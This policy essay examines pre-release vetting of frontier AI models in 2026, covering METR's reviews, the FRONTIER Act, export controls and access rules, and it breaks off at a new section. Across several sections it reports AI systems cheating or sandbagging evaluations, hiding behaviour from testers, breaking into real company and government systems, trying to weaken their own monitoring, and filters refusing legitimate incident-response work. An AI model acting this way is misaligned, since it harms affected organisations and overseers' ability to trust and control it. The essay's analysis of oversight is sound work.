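Testers also have to watch for models that cheat or deliberately underperform. UK AISI staff built a monitor to count attempts to cheat in their evaluations, and they treat the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some. In one cyber exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. Cheating usually inflates a score, whereas deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would lower it and so make a dangerous model look harmless. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that at the end of 2025 the institute knew models could sandbag when told to but had no evidence of any doing so unprompted. That finding is now a year old and covers models much weaker than current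 ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic tried to combine such evidence in its August *Risk Report* (2026). It argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not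 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with every improvement, so a reviewer has to start again with each new model. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, there is some hope that the same training will work on the next one.

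Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had accepted terms that let the company veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Three weeks later, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that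 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The second review suggests that access matters, since METR could test Anthropic's judgement against data that the public never sees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence that it thought was open to several interpretations.

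When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Testers cannot have this evidence before a model is released.

### Thirty days, $15 million and a secret benchmark

METR's reviews of the August report appeared in October and November. Under the June executive order, the government gets a covered model for at most 30 days, and it has to judge both the model and the developer's account of it. Thirty days may be enough to run an existing set of hacking tests. It leaves little time to design a new test after an unexpected result, and it is far too short to see how a model behaves over months of use.

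CAISI would have to do this work on its $15 million budget. Thomas says a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the budget would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers. More money would pay for more staff and hardware, but it would not produce an agreed test for deception.

A testing body can also lose capacity suddenly. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had allowed developers to launch after testers missed a 30-day deadline, a model submitted in mid-August could have been released without those tests.

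This caution is justified because testing for dangerous capabilities can itself do harm. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard the cases were to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

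Federal testing is also narrow because the June order's benchmark covers only hacking. It could miss a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, or a deceptive model like GPT-6.1 Astra. CAISI can look at other dangers under its agreements with developers, but the order's 30 days of access depend on the hacking threshold.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE assess the standard. These centres already have secure buildings and staff experienced in classified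 work, and they take no money from the AI companies. The 30-day limit leaves little time for another assessor, but one could check the benchmark itself between releases.

### Before the gate

On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was part of an internal exercise and served no customer. The agent found that it could make a government server run its instructions by sending them through the public Medicare statistics page, without an account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files.

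No release review could have stopped OpenAI's agent from getting into a Medicare portal in June, because nobody was releasing a model. OpenAI didn't notice the breach until mid-August, when it was going through old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). By then, the agent had reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

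Laboratories use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and sometimes never sell them. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called only "Model 2". According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a measure of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The gap had apparently grown by November 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop.

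A review before public release could even concentrate the danger inside the laboratory, because the developer's staff can go on using a blocked model that has access to the company's code and perhaps to the systems that monitor it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of its internal work, though they were still open about this in their written reasoning.

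Outsiders can review internal use if companies allow it. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). All four companies took part voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act and Thomas's self-regulatory body would require tests before internal use. Even these tests would come too late for some incidents, since an agent can reach the internet during training or during the tests themselves.

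### After the gate

A review covers one version of a model with one set of tools. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, so even a perfect report on the first would have been two versions out of date within five months. Small updates are too frequent for a reviewer to repeat every test on each one, but a reviewer who approves them without testing might miss an important change.

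New tools can change what a model does even if its weights stay the same. METR tested Mythos 5 on software tasks before release. A month later, UK AISI gave it a hacking task and an internet connection, and it targeted real people. A customer might connect a model to a company's email, a laboratory robot or a hundred copies of itself, and the testers would not have tried any of these setups.

For these reasons, Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact" and wants oversight to continue after release. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the work in a similar way: testers audit a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitors watch it in use, and investigators examine incidents afterwards. A pre-release review provides only the audit, but a company that keeps the model on its own servers can still monitor its use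 and investigate incidents.

### The defence of an imperfect test

Supporters of vetting can accept nearly all of these limits and still want the tests, because a short review will catch a model that fails once in a hundred attempts. Failures that common would do the most damage in the first days after launch. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests like these, without needing to prove anything about its rarest faults.

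Testing also gives defenders more time. A universal jailbreak that takes hours to find instead of minutes will deter some attackers and give the company's monitors a better chance of noticing the rest. A few weeks' notice also gives software maintainers and the company time for repairs. Anthropic took about two weeks to fix Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, so a 30-day review could have left enough time for the fix if someone had found the bypass early enough.

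Repeated testing works well for obvious, repeatable failures in closed models. It works less well when a model can tell that it is being tested, because a fault the model hides from testers may be common in ordinary use yet never appear in testing, however many times testers repeat the same kind of test. Testers would need exercises that the model cannot distinguish from real work, better tools for reading its internal states, or records of what it did when it had no reason to suspect a test. Companies hold most of those records, and the best ones come from customers after release.

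A pass can also do harm if people overestimate what it shows. A hospital may drop precautions after hearing that the government has "cleared" a model. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing what they tried, for how long, with which version and tools, and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. This would be difficult for hacking tests under the June order because the benchmark is classified, so a customer would learn little more than that the launch had gone ahead.

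## Who answers when a release decision is wrong

A few weeks of testing cannot rule out every fault, so whoever controls a release will sometimes approve a model that does harm or hold back one that would have done none. People may disagree about which mistake was made. If the White House was right about Fable 5's jailbreak in June, Anthropic had released a dangerous model, but if Anthropic was right, the Commerce Department took a harmless one away from everyone who used it.

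### Two kinds of error

A stricter test lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose developers submit 210 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a test flags nine of the dangerous ones and 20 of the harmless ones. The reviewer blocks all 29. A looser test might flag only four harmless models but miss four dangerous ones instead of one. The strict test may still be the better choice, since one catastrophe could do more harm than 20 unnecessary delays, but most of the developers it blocks would deserve to win an appeal.

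Wrongly blocking a model is also harder to notice than wrongly approving one. A dangerous model may cause a disaster that everyone can see, but if a harmless model is never released, a hospital that would have used it to find a security flaw doesn't know what it missed. Officials who fear blame therefore have more reason to block a model than to approve it, while a company losing sales every week has more reason to release it. In June, the department acted after Fable 5 had launched, so Anthropic's customers knew what they had lost, and one of them sued within 11 days. If officials had stopped the model before its release, few outsiders could have complained.

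### Who decides, and who pays

The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act as its example of mandatory review and Mark Thomas's design as its example of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

| Arrangement | Who decides, and by what standard | Published reasons | Who can appeal | Who pays if a harmful model goes out | Who pays if a harmless model is held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer, under its own safety framework | A system card that the developer writes | Nobody, since there is no order to challenge | Victims, then the developer if they sue | The developer and its customers |
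| Mandatory review | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Final orders only, with redactions | The developer, to the department and then to a court | Victims, then the developer if they sue; the assessor may lose its licence | The developer and its customers |
| Vendor-controlled access | The vendor, under rules it can change | The rules, but not individual decisions | Nobody; rejected applicants can reapply | Victims, then the vendor if they sue | Rejected applicants and the people they protect |
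| Export controls | The Commerce Department, on national security grounds | None required | The developer or a customer can sue, on narrow grounds | Victims, then the developer if they sue | The developer and its customers, including Americans in June |
| SRO | The SRO, using rules its supervisor has approved | The rules; sensitive test results may stay secret | The developer, to the SRO's board, the supervisor and then a court | Victims, then the developer if they sue | The developer and its customers, for as long as an appeal takes |

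Officials and assessors lose little whether they block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A company that makes its own release decisions has more at stake, because it loses sales when it is too cautious and may face lawsuits when it is too careless. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay, so even the developer doesn't bear the full risk.

Voluntary testing has no appeals process because the developer has the final say. This becomes a problem when officials ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI could refuse or comply, but it had no order to challenge in court. The Cato Institute raised a related concern about an earlier draft AI bill in Congress, which only told the Commerce Secretary to study "jawboning", or officials' informal pressure on speech. Cato wanted stronger protection, particularly after the June controls took two models offline without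 a public explanation.

Three of the arrangements let a developer appeal against a decision to block its model, but none lets outsiders appeal against a decision to release one. For example, someone living near a chemical plant who thought a new model could help someone attack the plant would have to persuade a court under ordinary law.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave no reasons. Just Security suggested that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models had similar weaknesses. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the incident showed the need for a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to deal with such risks.

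Under Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a "present or impending" danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably would not have met that standard if Anthropic was right that even its small, older model could produce the same exploit.

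The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts for at most 45 days. It must state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger.
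3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must show the developer all the information it relied on, and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts for 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the appeals court there. The order normally stays in force during the case.

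Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report twice a year on how the power was used. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. A violation lasting 45 days could therefore cost up to $450 million, about 0.03% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn. Executives would probably worry more about the bill's criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation.

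This process is much fairer to a developer than the June letter was, but its early stages depend heavily on the department. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on whether the Secretary's own order was justified. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, the judge considers whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order, and so could uphold one that was reasonable but wrong.

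The June controls lasted 18 days. A provisional order under the bill could have lasted just as long without a judge reviewing it or the department publishing it. But Anthropic would have seen the evidence and known what it had to fix, and Congress would have received the order by June 15.

The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But Lutnick's letter relied on the department's powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could use those powers and deny that a possible catastrophe was the reason. The bill covers actions based "in substantial part" on such a risk, so a court could question the official explanation, though this would be difficult if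 the department gave none. The rule would also do little about requests like the one to OpenAI, which were never enforceable.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge who comes first

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The threshold for harm would be much the same as the FRONTIER Act's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

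The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act a model could be offline while its developer tried to get it back online, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would normally stay available while the government tried to stop it. A company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales more easily than the public can recover from a biological attack, so the FRONTIER Act's approach is better when the danger is imminent.

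The draft would also have the court consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft left out the harm from keeping the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the case would be about a catastrophe, but a law that lists only the harms of blocking makes it easier for the developer's lawyers to argue that those harms matter more.

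Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. People would lose one of the few ways they have to contest a release.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. They could not make the department act. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

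Involving a judge early still makes sense because a court would make the government produce evidence before it could damage a company, which nobody did in June. Anthropic had suggested a compromise in its own framework that month, under which an agency could temporarily restrict a model in an imminent emergency, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. This would stop the model first and still get the evidence before a judge quickly, which could take weeks under the FRONTIER Act.

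Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the framework into legislative language but left out some things the company eventually wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that the text could become the starting point for negotiations. That seems right, because congressional staff who wanted a quick bill could have copied the weak provisions long before Anthropic proposed stronger ones.

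### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first company known to have challenged the June order in court was a customer, Legion LegalTech. The American legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement. Neither remedy would have compensated the company for what it lost while the model was offline.

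Congress largely exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so it is hard to challenge an export control merely for being unreasonable. Legion argued instead that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

The department withdrew the controls on June 30, before a judge ruled. No later ruling has been publicly reported. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, although Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose this one. The suit therefore did not settle whether the government can treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export.

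Anthropic did not join the case. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. A developer trying to get its main product back from a government department has good reason to be polite, so the right to sue may protect it less than it appears to. Its customers can be more confrontational, but they know less about the model and may not have seen the order.

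### Secrecy and the fear of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the government over military use of its models. In late 2025 the Pentagon had asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

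In court, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, argued that Anthropic might go beyond voicing objections and "manipulate the software" so that it didn't work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government imposed it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in military systems. It also conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust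 Anthropic. But officials had kept negotiating a contract with the company after the designation, and were later discussing sensitive work with its Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case about a different procurement rule was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The ruling makes it reasonable to suspect that the June export controls were also retaliation, but it does not show that they were. The controls came from a different department, followed a specific report from Amazon and ended after 18 days. Without written reasons, the suspicion is hard to confirm or dispel. Lin could compare the government's explanation with Trump's public posts, Hegseth's ultimatum and months of emails, but retaliation by an official who said less in public would be harder to prove.

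Secret standards add to the problem because a company can't show that the government treated it worse than a rival if it doesn't know what the rival had to do. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Several senators wrote to ask for information about the unpublished August framework, but a letter doesn't compel an answer the way a subpoena does. Anthropic's June framework would require an agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and would give developers a fast route to court if it didn't. This would help only if the agency also published enough about its decisions for developers to compare them.

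### Whether a pass should protect the developer

Suppose a model passes a review and later helps someone carry out an attack. The developer might say that it did everything the law required, and that victims should not be able to sue it over a danger the government's testers missed. Protection from lawsuits would make companies' costs more predictable and give them a reason to submit to a voluntary review.

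Anthropic's framework says that compliance with a federal system "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The company had taken a similar position in April on SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. It told Fortune (2026) that good legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI supported the bill's approach, saying that it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Fortune.

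Anthropic has the better argument. The developer knows more about its model than a reviewer can learn in 30 days, and can keep looking for faults after release. It would have less reason to keep looking if a pass ended its liability. Immunity would be especially hard to defend under a plan like OpenAI's, which lets a company launch if CAISI misses its deadline. Victims could then lose their right to sue over a model that CAISI never finished testing. A court could still treat a thorough review as evidence that the developer had been careful, without treating it as a complete defence.

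The FRONTIER Act leaves states' generally applicable laws in place, which would include ordinary negligence law, but it gives licensed assessors broad immunity. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need "clear and convincing evidence". A company that lost $1 billion in property could recover nothing from an assessor that had carelessly approved the model.

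Few organisations would assess models without some legal protection, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessor. Congress could instead cap an assessor's liability and require it to carry insurance, so that carelessness would cost it money without necessarily bankrupting it.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

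For decades, Congress tried to limit the president's control over some regulators by allowing their dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Rebecca Slaughter had this protection as a member of the Federal Trade Commission when Trump dismissed her in 2025. The Supreme Court's decision in her case ended that protection.

Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another as the regulator of frontier AI. The choice should depend on expertise and on how well the work fits the agency. Before the ruling, a supporter of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan could have argued that the SEC would resist White House pressure better than the Commerce Department. Now the president can dismiss SEC commissioners as easily as he can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, and the Commerce Department has CAISI's testers.

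A law can still give part of the decision to people the president can't dismiss. Thomas would rely on the private governors of a self-regulatory organization, and the FRONTIER Act on licensed assessors, but neither group could overrule a determined Commerce Secretary. A federal judge, who is appointed for life, could. The ruling therefore strengthens Anthropic's case for bringing in a court early, but it doesn't strengthen the case for leaving a dangerous model online until the court decides.

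Another argument for presidential control is that voters can punish a president whose officials approve a dangerous model or ban a useful one, but they can't vote out the governors of a private regulator. This works only if voters know who made the decision and why.

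## Who is shut out

Controlling a release keeps some people away from a model, at least for a time, and often excludes them from the discussion of the rules too. Some exclusions protect everyone, as when a vendor turns down a criminal gang. Many of the others are side effects of where a company or an official set the limits on access, and they affect different people under each arrangement. The last row of the table uses Mark Thomas's design for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

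| Arrangement | Who loses out | Exclusion that serves safety | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Allied testers, uninvited companies, the public | Test questions and attack methods stay secret | Outsiders can't see the terms or how officials choose partners |
| Mandatory review | Customers waiting for a result; developers just above a threshold | A dangerous model reaches nobody while testers examine it | Fixed costs weigh most on the smallest companies covered |
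| Vendor-controlled access | Defenders without approval | Attackers don't get the strongest tools | Filters also block defenders' work |
| Export controls | Foreign users and staff | Hostile intelligence services lose access | Allies lose it too, and in June so did Americans |
| SRO | Foreign developers, the public | Only people with security clearances see sensitive tests | Foreign developers follow rules they can't vote on |

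### Allied governments and foreign staff

The June export controls shut out all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to an allied government's testers, UK AISI, until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

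Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the government to add international partners quickly. By late September, Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

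The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration. The institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November.

The official's reason applies better to customers than to testers. A foreign customer might use a model against an American network, so it helps to patch the network first. A testing institute looks for the model's faults, and the main risks of giving it access are that the model leaks or a test goes wrong. A test did go wrong in July, when Mythos 5 took actions against real people during a UK AISI exercise. That would have been a better reason for caution than the one the official gave.

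The delay itself probably did little harm, since UK AISI could not resume most of its own testing until about October 1. A lasting ban would have done much more harm, including to Americans. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. CAISI, by comparison, has $15 million a year.

In June, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had warned about American control of access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, but objects that a few officials and companies now decide this as a matter of national security. It asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for people who are excluded. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but it does so under published articles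 of the AI Act, whereas the US order relies on a classified threshold. Even so, RUSI says laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

RUSI also expects excluded countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a group including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such projects are weak evidence that American restrictions drive countries away, because some began before the restrictions. Chile's president, for example, announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February, four months before the export controls. Still, a government that saw Fable 5 become unavailable overnight has one more reason to pay for an alternative.

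Narrower rules could keep most of the safety benefit. An export control could target hostile military and intelligence users instead of all foreigners, and exempt a laboratory's vetted staff from the start. A standing agreement could let UK AISI and CAISI test a model at the same time, using American servers if leaks are a concern. The August framework could have settled this, but Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

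### Defenders outside the partner list

Many American defenders are outside the list too. The White House order gives no criteria for a hospital or power company to tell whether it qualifies as a trusted partner. By September, membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but nobody outside the administration knew how it worked.

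Developers may not have known much more. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that the Cato Institute's Juan Londoño called the order a step in the right direction but warned that giving officials so much discretion could let them use access as a weapon against companies.

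The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish "function-based criteria" for trusted partners, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would presumably concern what an organisation does, such as running a water system or maintaining widely used software, rather than its size or contacts.

Published criteria would not make the list much longer, and there are good reasons to keep it short. Suppose each partner had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month would be about 10% with 20 partners, roughly the number in GPT-5.6's preview, and 63% with 200. Limiting the number of partners can therefore improve safety, but excluding a regional power company because it has no lobbyist in Washington does not. Officials could reduce the conflict between keeping the list short and helping more organisations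 by admitting those that work for many others. For example, one security centre could scan software for hundreds of rural hospitals but add only one name to the list.

Safeguards can also shut out defenders who already have an account. In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and said it would usually have taken days.

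According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the OpenAI models behind the attack had been running without some of the safeguards that apply to the company's customers. The attacker therefore faced fewer restrictions than the defender.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks concluded the United States should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", though his business depends on such models. In its own disclosure, the company is more careful, stating that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models and blaming filters that could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. This reading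 is better because removing the filters would also help attackers.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng's team had the same problem as Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the team, which wanted to scan a program called OpenWorker.

OpenAI already had a trusted access programme when Hugging Face was attacked, but it brought Hugging Face into the programme only afterwards, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, thought the real gap was that no frontier provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards, which slightly overstates the problem given OpenAI's programme. Even Anthropic's two-day target for approving incident responders may be too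 slow, since an attacker could finish within that time.

Vendors could encourage companies to enrol before they need help, and give known responders temporary access within an hour, with a full review of the records afterwards. Some defenders would still prefer to run models on their own machines. Hugging Face considered it a benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

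### Smaller developers

Critics of binding rules say the rules protect the leading companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whether a laboratory has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Supporters reply that the rules apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios describes these models as the shared target of the three chief executives' plans.

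Readers can check that reply against the published thresholds. The companies in this table are invented, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have enough revenue and spending to fit the last row.

| Developer | July FRONTIER Act | New York's RAISE Act | Anthropic's June framework | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that builds an app on another company's model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
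| New laboratory: 2 × 10²⁶ training operations, $20 million in revenue, $300 million a year spent on AI | Model reports and incident reports | Exempt | Exempt | Full member |
| Growing laboratory: same model size, $600 million in revenue, $1.5 billion a year spent on AI | Also a safety framework and yearly audit | Covered | Covered | Full member |
| Leading laboratory: same model size or larger, $20 billion in revenue, $15 billion a year spent on AI | Also a licensed assessor | Covered | Covered | Full member |

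Nearly every AI start-up belongs in the first row, since the United States has only about five frontier laboratories. The companies that pass the computing threshold are harder to identify exactly, because laboratories seldom publish how many operations they used.

The companies most at risk are those that have only just become large enough for a tier with heavier requirements. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of the leading laboratory's revenue, but 40% for a company that had barely entered the FRONTIER Act's middle tier with $50 million in revenue. To enter that tier, however, the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The $20 million would therefore be at most about 6% of its average yearly AI spending, which could slow a new competitor but would rarely be enough to stop one.

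The reply therefore works well for the July bill but less well for Thomas's design, under which a laboratory with almost no revenue would have to pass the same tests as Google. A vote on the rules may not help much if a company can't afford the staff to follow them.

Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer has 30 employees. Tests for dangerous abilities should apply to such a model regardless of its developer's revenue, though paperwork requirements could differ. CAISI could test small developers' models for free, and Congress could give a company a year to prepare after it enters a tier with heavier requirements.

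Incumbents may gain more from informal vetting than from any of these laws, because informal vetting has no published exemption and favors companies that know the right officials. RUSI points out that laboratories that cooperate early with the government can gain an advantage in winning public contracts, and that each laboratory has to negotiate its own terms until there is a common standard. Publishing the August framework would remove part of this advantage without making any model more dangerous.

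### The public's seat

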